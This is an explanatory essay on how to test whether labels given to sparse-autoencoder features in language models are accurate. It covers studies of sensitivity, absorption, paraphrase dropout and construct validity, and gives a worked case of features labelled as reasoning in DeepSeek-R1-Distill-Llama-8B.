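Tian and colleagues measured misses directly. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a feature's 15 activating examples and asked it to write new texts that kept what the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. They then ran ten new texts per feature through the model being studied and recorded the feature's sensitivity, the share of those texts on which it fired.

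Tian and colleagues did not show GPT-4.1-mini a label, because a miss could then have meant either that the feature was unreliable or that the label was wrong. In early trials, adding automatic labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The method measures sensitivity to texts that resemble the activating windows, and those texts may cover much less than the concept in the label. If every example for a feature contains "sorry", the new texts should contain it too, so the feature could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss every apology phrased another way.

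The main results come from an SAE with about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 remained after the filter removed those whose shortened windows no longer worked. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test. About 94% of those 1,347 features fired on more than half of the new texts. The other 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less, so a feature with a high-scoring label could still miss at least 80% of the new texts.

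With only ten texts per feature, chance could explain some of the 82 features that scored 0.5 or less. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score that low about 3% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less fewer than once in 10,000 times, so chance can hardly explain the 23 features that did. Some of those 23 low scores may have another cause. Eight features with high label scores never fired, and for three of them the new texts often began with the word meant to activate the feature, so that word had no earlier context.

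To check the quality of the new texts, Tian and colleagues had human annotators compare 102 texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated, so poor writing alone does not explain the failures. But two texts can look alike to a person and still differ in some detail that the feature depends on. In that case, the feature may be consistent and the reader's idea of it too broad.

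Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with 1 million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs. Wider SAEs tend to have more specific features, which are often easier to label from their windows. These results suggest that switching to a wider SAE makes labels more precise but also leads to more misses.

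### When a specific feature replaces a general one

One known cause of misses is absorption, in which a general feature does not fire on a relevant text because a more specific one fires instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not fire on a text about algebra because an "algebra" feature does.

The training objective encourages this. Suppose an algebra text adds two perpendicular directions of length one to the model's vector, m for mathematics in general and a for algebra in particular. An SAE can rebuild m + a with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total activation of 2. Alternatively, the algebra feature can use the direction (m + a)/√2, which also has length one. It then needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, and the mathematics feature can stay off. Both rebuild m + a exactly, but the second has a smaller L1 penalty and uses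 one fewer feature.

The windows for the mathematics feature would show geometry, statistics and arithmetic, so "mathematics" would describe them all accurately even if the feature did not activate on algebra. With 15 windows, a reader would find it hard to notice that algebra was missing. A test on new algebra texts would reveal the gap immediately.

Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern they call sharding, in which several features have nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the text Zhang and Wang examined, the first fired 316 times, the second fired 57 times, and the two fired together only 7 times. Among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5% fired mostly in different places, as in sharding.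 In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with absorption.

In both patterns, a single feature can have low sensitivity while a group of features covers the concept well. A test of whether the model represents mathematics at all should therefore use the group, but anyone planning to use one feature as a detector needs to know that feature's own sensitivity.

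### When a paraphrase pushes a feature below the cutoff

A second cause is specific to TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features stay on when a text is reworded. They define the sensitivity of feature i as

S_i = E_{x: A_i(x)=1} P_{x′~Para(x)} [A_i(x′) = 1]

A_i(x) is 1 if the feature is on for text x and 0 if it is off, and Para(x) is the set of paraphrases of x. The researchers paraphrase the texts that turn the feature on and find the average share of paraphrases on which it is still on.

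Whether a feature survives depends partly on its competitors. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 3.10, 1.70 and 1.69, so the first two are on. After a paraphrase the scores are 3.05, 1.68 and 1.71. The second feature's score has barely changed, but the third has overtaken it, so it is now off. The gap that decides this is the margin, the difference between the lowest score that makes the cut and the highest that doesn't:

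m = a_(k) − a_(k+1)

The feature in the example was only 0.01 from the cutoff. In one real case, where only the top 128 features could be active, a feature ranked 128th, 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it ranked 155th and was off. Across all the cases in GPT-2, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

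Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features, meaning those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k made the SAE better at rebuilding the model's vectors but made its rare features less reliable. The share of texts with a margin below 0.01 rose from 10% when k was 32 to 54% when k was 128. Features active on at least half of inputs were hardly affected.

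These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose slightly when more features were active. Several differences in method might explain this. Tian and colleagues used much wider SAEs, mostly without a fixed k, and tested newly written texts instead of paraphrases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, so their activations differ from the token-by-token ones shown in windows. Their rare features are also fairly common compared with those on a dashboard. The Neuronpedia feature for "windows", active on 0.010% of tokens, would have been too rare to include. Neither study establishes how width and the number of active features affect sensitivity in general.

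Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training. For each feature that is on in the original text, they added a penalty of

λ × max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′)))

where a_i(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase and B(x′) summarises the scores of the eight features just below the cutoff. The penalty is zero once the feature beats those competitors by at least γ, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. On texts that the researchers had not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points, with almost no loss in rebuilding accuracy. Even so, the repaired features still dropped out of nearly half the paraphrases. The gain was also much smaller in a Qwen model, at 1.7 points, and in Gemma 2 9B sensitivity fell by 0.8 points.

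A miss on a paraphrase is not always a fault. Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out that some rare features may properly track wording or grammar, which a paraphrase changes. For example, if a feature activates on "I'm sorry I'm late" but not on "I apologise for being late", the miss is evidence against the label "apology" but is expected under the label "the word 'sorry'".

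## How a controlled test of a concept is designed

To choose between "apology" and "the word 'sorry'", a researcher needs texts for which the two labels predict different activations. Psychologists worked on a similar problem in the 1950s, because a questionnaire score can also have several explanations.

### Construct validity in psychology

An employer who selects workers with a block-sorting test can compare the scores with how well those workers later do the job. There is no comparable outcome for checking whether a test measures anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how to validate a test when no single criterion fully defines what it is meant to measure.

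In their example, scores on an invented test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would probably sweat at the news too. Other correlations can help decide between these explanations. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, as expected if it measures proneness to anxiety. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

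Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. The network gives the construct its meaning and supplies predictions that can fail. They reject explanations that a researcher adjusts to fit any result: "Rationalization is not construct validation." The researcher must also state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. If one person counts only open attacks as aggression and another also counts hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggression and the second that it does.

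In a test of a feature, texts take the place of test-takers, the activation is the score, and the label is the interpretation of that score. If the label "apology" is right, the feature should activate strongly on apologies in any wording and weakly on thanks, sympathy and phrases such as "a sorry state of affairs". A label such as "Arabic script" needs much less testing, because a single criterion settles whether a text fits it. People agree on most apologies but have no rule that covers every case, and they agree less about deception.

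Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. They reprinted data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates on several traits and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test, so the method affected the scores far more than the trait did.

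They therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring one trait. Discriminant evidence is a low correlation with measures of other traits, and a test can fail because that correlation is too high. For instance, three subtests of a social intelligence test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was no evidence that they measured a separate trait.

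In a test of a feature, the wording of the texts is the nearest equivalent to a method of measurement. If a feature activates strongly on ten apologies that all contain "sorry", it may be responding to the word rather than the concept. High activation on apologies in other words would be convergent evidence that the feature represents apology. Discriminant evidence would be low activation on texts that contain "sorry" without apologizing, or that express a neighbouring concept such as sympathy.

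The psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to validity, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of the concept it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance means that its scores depend on something else. A feature thought to represent apologies would have both faults if it stayed inactive on "please forgive me" and activated on "a sorry state". The researcher's own test can also have these faults. For example, if every apology in a set of texts contains "sorry", the set under-represents apologies, however many texts it includes.

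### Why windows cannot confirm the label they suggested

The label "apology" fits a feature's windows because somebody wrote it to fit them. The same windows could have led to the same label if the feature responded only to the word "sorry". The fit is about equally likely whether the feature responds to apologies in general or only to that word, so it gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

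New windows from the same corpus can show that a label describes only a coincidence in the first 15 windows, but they cannot separate a concept from a cue that usually accompanies it. Suppose 90% of the "sorry" tokens in the corpus occur in apologies. If a feature responds only to "sorry", about 90% of its new windows will contain apologies, and the incorrect label "apology" will appear to pass the test.

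A real feature in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) may be a case of this. Neuronpedia labeled it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its peak token was always "forever", in many different contexts. The paper's method, which writes labels from a feature's direction instead of its windows, produced "forever". The windows are compatible with both labels. Deciding between them would require testing the feature on "everlasting" and "for all time", and then on a sentence such as "he takes forever to get dressed", which has the word but describes nothing eternal.

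### Building the test

The researcher should first define the concept without looking at the feature's activations. An apology, for example, could be defined as a passage in which a writer accepts responsibility for harming or inconveniencing someone and expresses regret to that person for it. This definition excludes condolences and self-pity. It should also specify whether a report such as "she apologised to her brother" counts. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they were measuring, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested. When no agreed definition exists, they suggest stating what the concept excludes. People who have not seen the activations should then label each test text as an apology or not, and the researcher can drop the texts on which their labels differ.

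The next step is to list rival cues. The windows are very useful for this because they show what the apologies had in common. The list might include the word "sorry", the phrase "I am", a polite tone, and subjects such as late deliveries. Each cue could explain the same windows, and a test can rule out only the cues that it varies separately from the concept.

The researcher then writes texts that combine concept and cue in every possible way. With one concept and one cue there are four kinds of text:

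| | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I broke your vase, and I am sorry." | "I broke your vase. Please forgive me." |
| No apology | "Your vase was in a sorry state today." | "Your vase was in a poor state today." |

All four texts concern a vase, so a response to vases cannot be mistaken for a response to apologies. Other sets of four would cover such events as a missed meeting or a lost letter. The bottom-left text is the matched negative.

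A longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. If each token had an independent 1% chance of activating the feature by accident, a text of 10 tokens would activate it about 10% of the time and a text of 40 tokens about 33% of the time. If the apologies were longer than the other texts, length alone could make the feature look sensitive to apologies.

Word order needs more care than in a test with human readers, because the activation at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token. The activation at "sorry" must therefore be identical in "I am sorry for the delay" and "I am sorry for your loss". To test whether the feature distinguishes apology from sympathy at that token, the researcher has to put the distinguishing context before it, as in "I lost your letter. I am sorry" and "You lost your father. I am sorry". A neutral opening sentence also keeps the important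 words away from the start of the text, where activations can be unusual.

The researcher next chooses an activation measure that works for all four kinds of text, such as the highest activation on any ordinary token. The activation at "sorry" would not work, because half the texts do not contain that word. If the test also counts how often the feature fires, the researcher should choose the threshold beforehand, using other texts. Otherwise, they could easily pick whichever threshold makes the label look best.

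Finally, the test texts should use new wording. Apologies copied from the windows would partly repeat the evidence that suggested the label. Using several writers who have not seen the windows also helps prevent one writer's habit, such as beginning every apology with "Please", from becoming a new cue. Language models can write the texts cheaply, but each model's writing has its own patterns, so the researcher should compare results across writers, whether they are people or models.

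### Reading the four averages

Suppose the researcher writes 40 texts of each kind and finds these mean activations:

| | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| No apology | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Three calculations summarise the table. The concept effect is the average change when a text becomes an apology and the cue stays the same. The cue effect is the average change when "sorry" appears and the concept stays the same. The interaction is how much the concept effect differs between texts with and without the cue.

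concept effect = ½ [(6.0 − 5.4) + (0.6 − 0.2)] = 0.5

cue effect = ½ [(6.0 − 0.6) + (5.4 − 0.2)] = 5.3

interaction = (6.0 − 5.4) − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2

The cue effect is more than ten times as large as the concept effect, so "the word 'sorry'" is much the better label.

Looking only at the strongest windows would have led to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 "sorry" tokens, 900 of them in apologies, and the activations in each group follow a bell curve around the averages above with a standard deviation of 0.5. All ten of the strongest windows would then be apologies about 98% of the time. Even if only half of the "sorry" tokens were in apologies, the top ten would contain an average of only 0.3 windows that weren't apologies. A difference of 0.6 between the two averages is enough to fill the top of the ranking with apologies, and apologies without "sorry" would activate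 too weakly to appear near it.

A significance test could also mislead here. With the same standard deviation and 40 independent texts of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the concept effect runs from about 0.35 to 0.65. A researcher who reported only that apologies significantly raise the activation would be correct, but would omit that the increase is slight. Cronbach and Meehl warn that rejecting the hypothesis of no relationship is not enough, because the task is to say how far the score reflects the construct.

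Other results would lead to other labels. The second and third rows below are also invented.

| Apology with "sorry" | Apology without | "Sorry" without apology | Neither | Concept effect | Cue effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

The second row supports the label "apology" because the feature responds strongly to apologies that lack the word and hardly at all to the word without an apology. The label would have passed a serious test, but a polite tone or an admission of fault could still explain these numbers, so it would need further tests with those cues.

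In the third row, the feature activates only when the concept and the cue are both present. The concept and cue effects are equal and fairly large, but reporting either alone would be misleading. The large interaction suggests a narrower label, such as "apologies containing 'sorry'". A feature that responds to the phrase "I am sorry" would also produce this pattern, because the non-apologies contain "a sorry state" instead. Testing condolences that contain "I am sorry" would distinguish the two labels.

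### Controls for particular words in published studies

Researchers who study grammar already use designs of this kind. In "The key near the cabinets is", the verb must agree with "key", although "cabinets" is closer. The number of the subject is the concept, and the number of the nearer noun, the distractor, is a misleading cue. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) crossed singular and plural subjects with singular and plural distractors, and used separate sets of words for selecting features and for testing.

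For their largest model, the researchers divided 280 nouns into 70 blocks of four, with two subjects and two distractors in each. No noun appeared in two blocks or in both roles. Each block yielded 32 sentence pairs (2 subjects × 2 distractors × 4 prepositions × 2 distractor numbers). They treated the block as the independent unit when estimating uncertainty, because 32 sentences built from four nouns provide much less information than 32 unrelated sentences would.

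Zhang and colleagues tested how groups of features affect the model's output rather than whether the features' labels are accurate, but the lexical control works the same way. In one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, they chose 12 features using one set of nouns and then tested them on another. Copying the features' activations from a singular sentence into its plural partner, or the reverse, switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" on 99 of 116 new inputs. An effect limited to the original nouns could not have produced this result. However, all the sentences follow one template, so the result provides little evidence about agreement in more complicated English.

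Delisle and Tan built 32,000 agreement prompts from ten templates, 40 subjects and 20 distractors, with each subject and distractor in both the singular and plural. Changing the subject's number changes the correct verb. The control is to change the distractor's number, which alters the text in a similar way but leaves the correct verb the same. They used different templates, as well as different words, for selecting features, for validation and for the final tests.

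*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) changes one part of the sentence at a time. One condition replaces the subjects with 13 new nouns for people, such as "lawyer" and "painter". Another keeps the original nouns but tests 36 new verb pairs, such as "runs" and "run". If a result held for new nouns but failed for new verbs, that would suggest it depends on the original verbs.

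Parts of speech are a harder case, since many words nearly always belong to the same one. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify each token's part of speech from its SAE features in Llama 3 8B. It was right 88% of the time. To find out how much of this could come from memorising words, they assigned each word a random part of speech, so that "of" might always count as a verb, and trained the probe again on these labels, which it still predicted correctly 54% of the time.

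Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap that word identity plays a minor role. Their own results make this doubtful, because a probe given only the model's initial vector for each token, before any context had been added, was also right 88% of the time. The random-label control shows that real parts of speech are easier to learn than arbitrary ones, but not that the SAE features contain more than each word's usual part of speech. Words such as "drink", which can be a noun or a verb, would be a better test because the word stays the same while the concept changes. The researchers found that some features for verbs also fired on nouns of this kind.

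They also ran a thorough discriminant test. For each part of speech they selected a small group of features, then measured how often each group fired on every part of speech in new text:

D(c) = M(c, c) ÷ Σ M(c, c′)

M(c, c′) is the share of tokens of category c on which at least one feature selected for category c′ is active, and the sum runs over all 17 categories. D is 1 if only the group selected for c fires on tokens of that category, and about 0.06 if every group fires equally often. The average D was 0.27. The noun group fired on 95% of nouns, but D for nouns was only 0.34, so a noun activated about 2.8 of the 17 groups on average (0.95 ÷ 0.34). Labelling the group "noun features" after checking only that it fires on nouns would hide most of this overlap.

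### Is the Mechanistic Validity verdict fair?

The Mechanistic Validity framework is a set of criteria for judging claims about the inner workings of models. Its page on SAE features, *Case Study*, assesses them as a class from five points of view, including construct validity and measurement, and rates the evidence weak on all five. Its overall verdict is "Proposed to Causally suggestive", the two lowest tiers of its scale. The best individual features come close to "Causally suggestive", and most stay at "Proposed".

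Much of this is fair. The page describes strongly activating examples as circular evidence for a label, for the reason given above. A "deception" feature, for example, might respond to formal language with negations. The page also raises the question of whether researchers have shown that such a feature stays off for sarcasm and fiction. Nobody has shown this kind of selectivity for the great majority of features on a public dashboard. The page then arranges the evidence in a grid modelled on Campbell and Fiske's, using four methods: two SAEs trained from different random starts, a probe and an analysis of the model's weights. It includes results only for the comparison between the two SAEs.

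If people can identify deceptive texts without consulting a "deception" feature, the feature's failure to activate on new ones is good evidence against its label. The page's argument that this would not be a proper refutation, because the feature's activations defined it in the first place, goes too far. The activations define only the feature, and the label is a separate hypothesis. The test becomes circular only if the researcher then decides that those texts were not really deceptive.

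The page's verdict of "Not tested" on whether features are specific to their concepts is also inaccurate for SAE features as a class. Its statement elsewhere that such testing is rare is closer to the truth. Bricken and colleagues compared their Arabic feature with Unicode in 2023, Liu and colleagues tested descriptions against near misses, and Bondielli and colleagues measured every group of features against every part of speech. These studies show that the tests are feasible, but they cover a tiny fraction of features and some of their results are unfavourable, so they hardly change the verdict on a typical label.

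The page also conflates whether features are real units of the model's computation, which is its main subject, with whether their labels are accurate. These questions need different evidence. Whether a second SAE finds the same feature matters for the first question, but a label such as "apology" can accurately describe when a feature fires even if no other SAE contains that feature.

### When the model's concept differs from the human one

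A feature might respond to a real regularity that people have no word for. It could fire on apologies, condolences and polite refusals because all of them soften something unwelcome. A test built around the concept of an apology would then count its responses to condolences and refusals as failures, even though nothing is wrong with the feature.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, raises a related concern about giving psychological tests to language models. A model can endorse "I worry about the future" without having anything like human anxiety, and good statistics do not show what its score refers to. Lin recommends developing computational analogs, which keep a construct's role in a theory but allow for differences between brains and models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, instead recommends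 starting with the human construct and its nomological network, because people will understand a word such as "reasoning" in its human sense. Researchers would then revise the network if models turn out to differ.

Freiesleben's approach suits feature labels, which are ordinary words written for human readers. Someone who reads "apology" on a dashboard will expect the feature to fire on apologies and not on refusals. Lin's worry applies fully to the claim that a feature represents the model's own remorse, but it applies less to the label "apology", because whether a text contains an apology does not depend on the model having any experience.

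A failed test can also show how to improve a label. Cronbach and Meehl describe an investigator who reinterprets an intelligence test as a measure of skill with words, then has to reconsider when a block puzzle with mimed instructions turns out to measure the same thing. A researcher might similarly relabel a feature that fires on condolences and refusals as "softening bad news", but must test that label on new texts because the old ones suggested it. Changing the label after every failure without ever testing it on new texts is what Cronbach and Meehl mean by rationalization.

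### Constructed texts and the cost of testing

Test texts such as 40 short messages about vases are artificial, and a model may respond to them in unusual ways. Bondielli and colleagues tested groups of features on short made-up sentences such as "I see the dog". The groups detected 94% of the parts of speech present, but only 19% of the detections were correct. Some of the incorrect detections came from features that responded to the first token, whatever it was. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentences, the activations that had appeared on "I" moved to the "1".

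Natural texts avoid the artefacts of constructed ones, but they bring back the confounds that the test was meant to remove. A corpus search for uses of "sorry" that are not apologies might return mostly football reports and political commentary, which also differ from apologies in subject and tone. It is probably best to run both versions. If the cue effect is large in both constructed and natural texts, neither artificial style nor subject matter is likely to explain it. If the results disagree, something else about the texts matters. Other checks with natural text, such as inserting a suspected trigger into unrelated passages, can also help.

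The amount of writing needed to test an SAE's features depends mainly on the number of concepts. The SAE computes all its features' activations at once, so a single set of apology texts tests every feature's response to apologies. If each feature needed its own 160 texts, an SAE with 34 million features would require more than 5 billion, and people would have to check that they express the right concepts.

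Testing a random sample of 400 features is enough to estimate how reliable an SAE's labels are in general, giving the share that pass to within about 5 percentage points. Full testing is worthwhile for the few features that people intend to rely on, for instance to monitor a model or steer its behaviour.

Testing many features on the same texts also risks selecting one whose effect is due to chance. If one feature in 10,000 shows a large concept effect by chance, a search through a million features will find about 100 of them, and the feature with the largest effect may well be one of these. Delisle and Tan guard against this by using separate words and templates for selection and testing. An apology test can guard against it by choosing the feature on one half of the sets and measuring its concept and cue effects on the other.

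## A worked case of features labelled as reasoning

Reasoning is harder to test for than apology, because people disagree more about what counts as reasoning and written reasoning is full of stock phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports finding features responsible for reasoning in a language model. Another group tested features from the same SAE, along with many others, and found none that met its definition of a reasoning feature.

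Both groups use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The SAE takes activations from layer 19 and has 65,536 features.

### Choosing features by nearby words

DeepSeek-R1's working contains many words that people use when they think aloud, and Galichin and colleagues guessed that these words mark the moments when the model is reasoning. They compared how often each word appeared in DeepSeek-R1's working and in reference solutions to the same problems, then removed words that are also common in books. From the rest, they chose ten that express doubt, reflection or exploration, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively".

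Their ReasonScore then ranks each feature by its activity around the ten words:

ReasonScore_i = r_i × H_i^0.7 − o_i

Here r_i is feature i's share of the SAE's total activation near the ten words, counting from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it, and o_i is its share everywhere else. H_i measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 if it all falls near one word to 1 if every word gets the same amount.

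Suppose a feature accounts for 0.5% of the activation near the ten words and 0.05% elsewhere. If its activation is spread evenly over all ten words, it scores 0.0045. If it is spread evenly over only two, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.0017. If only "wait" activates it, H is 0 and the score is −0.0005. The formula therefore excludes features that respond to only one word, but a feature that responds to several of the words in any kind of text could still score well.

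Galichin and colleagues read the activating windows of the 200 highest-scoring features by hand. They kept 46 that fired reliably across different tasks when the model was expressing uncertainty, exploring options or reflecting on earlier steps, and that made fitting output words more likely. The windows came from the same collection of reasoning texts as the scores, so they could not show what the features do when the same words appear in other kinds of text, such as a novel or a recipe.

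### Steering the selected features

To test whether the 46 features affect the model's answers, the researchers steered them one at a time. While the model wrote, they multiplied the feature's direction by twice the feature's maximum activation and added the result to the model's internal vector. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points.

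They then tested the nine best features, plus one that shortened the model's working, on two more benchmarks, AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table shows accuracy for some of these features, with the average length of the working in brackets, in thousands of tokens.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
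| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Six features raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, and five of those also lengthened the working on all three. The sixth, feature 61104, produced the largest gain on AIME while slightly shortening the working, so longer working cannot fully explain the gains in accuracy.

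The gains are less secure than they look. The 13.4-point rise on AIME came from the best of ten features and amounts to four more problems out of 30. The MATH-500 results partly reflect selection, because the researchers chose nine of the features for their high scores on that benchmark. They did not use AIME or GPQA in that choice, so the six features that improved scores on both are better evidence. In the first version of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), the researchers called their results "the first mechanistic account of reasoning in LLMs", but in the later version they call them only a first step.

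### Do the features appear only after fine-tuning?

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the base model already had these features. They trained an SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary text, then continued training after changing the model, the text or both. They counted a feature as present if any direction in the new SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

| SAE trained on | Top 200 features present | 46 verified features present |
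|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 17% | 4% |
| Both changed, text first | 78% | 60% |
| Both changed, model first | 73% | 51% |

The third row is the most informative because the base model was given the same "wait" and "perhaps" as the reasoning model. If the 46 features simply detected words, an SAE for the base model should probably have contained similar features. But fine-tuning may have changed the direction in which the model represents those words, and the method would then count an equivalent feature as absent. The method also missed at least 40% of the verified features even with the right model and the right text. Comparing when the features fire, as well as their directions, would help show whether the base model has equivalent features.

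Other work on the same two models suggests that the base model already represents something the reasoning model uses to backtrack, which means to abandon one line of reasoning and try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the base model on the reasoning model's text and averaged its vectors from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began. They then subtracted the average for the whole text to get a direction. Adding that direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model did not.

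The equivalent directions from the reasoning model and the base model had a similarity of about 0.74, so fine-tuning seems to have given the model a new use for a direction it already had. This shows that a feature's absence from a base model's SAE is weak evidence that the base model lacks the underlying information. The result doesn't directly contradict the table, because Ward and colleagues worked at layer 10 and did not use SAE features.

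In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models towards different kinds of reasoning step and let a reasoning model decide when to apply each one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 37.8% to 63.4%, compared with 83.4% for the reasoning model. Part of the gain may come from the steering directions themselves, since Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model reproduce the reasoning model's sentences.

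### A stricter definition of a reasoning feature

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must activate reliably on reasoning about many subjects and much less on other text. It must not activate on other text just because the text contains words or phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore". It must still activate when the reasoning is paraphrased without changing its logic. Ma and colleagues count deduction, counterfactual thinking and deliberate planning as reasoning.

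They chose candidates separately for each configuration, meaning a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each one they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, cut them to at most 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

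d = (average on reasoning texts − average on ordinary texts) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. Two configurations, one for each reasoning dataset, used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. Because this selection rule differed from theirs, some of the 46 verified features may never have been candidates.

Many candidates were poor reasoning detectors. In one Gemma 3 configuration, Ma and colleagues also picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text. On average, one of these features activated more strongly on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary text only about two-thirds of the time. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens may be partly responsible. If the cut kept the start of each reasoning text, the sample would contain many openings such as "First, I need to" and few later passages where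 a model identifies a mistake.

The candidate features also depended heavily on the dataset. For a given Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen using maths reasoning were also chosen using reasoning about general questions. A feature for reasoning itself should have appeared in both lists.

### Injecting words into ordinary text

The second criterion is the easiest to test directly. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most, then inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a whole phrase. They compared the feature's activations on the edited texts with those on 500 unedited texts, again using Cohen's d, and classified each feature by its strongest response to any of the eight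 methods.

| Class | Cohen's d | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Gemma 2 2B, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 37% | 1% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 18% | 7% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 28% | 35% |
| Context-dependent | Under 0.2, or not significant | 17% | 57% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidate features responded to the inserted tokens across 22 configurations, although their appendix lists 43% for two Gemma 2 configurations. These percentages include weak effects. Counting only medium and large effects would reduce the share from 83% to 55% for the Llama model in the table and from 43% to 8% for the Gemma model.

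If activations follow bell curves with equal spread, a d of 0.2 means that a text with inserted tokens activates the feature more than an unedited text 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a d of 0.8, this rises to 71%. With 500 texts in each group, an unaffected feature would reach 0.2 by luck less than 1% of the time, even taking the best of eight attempts. The weak effects are therefore mostly real, but they are too small to show that a feature is a word detector.

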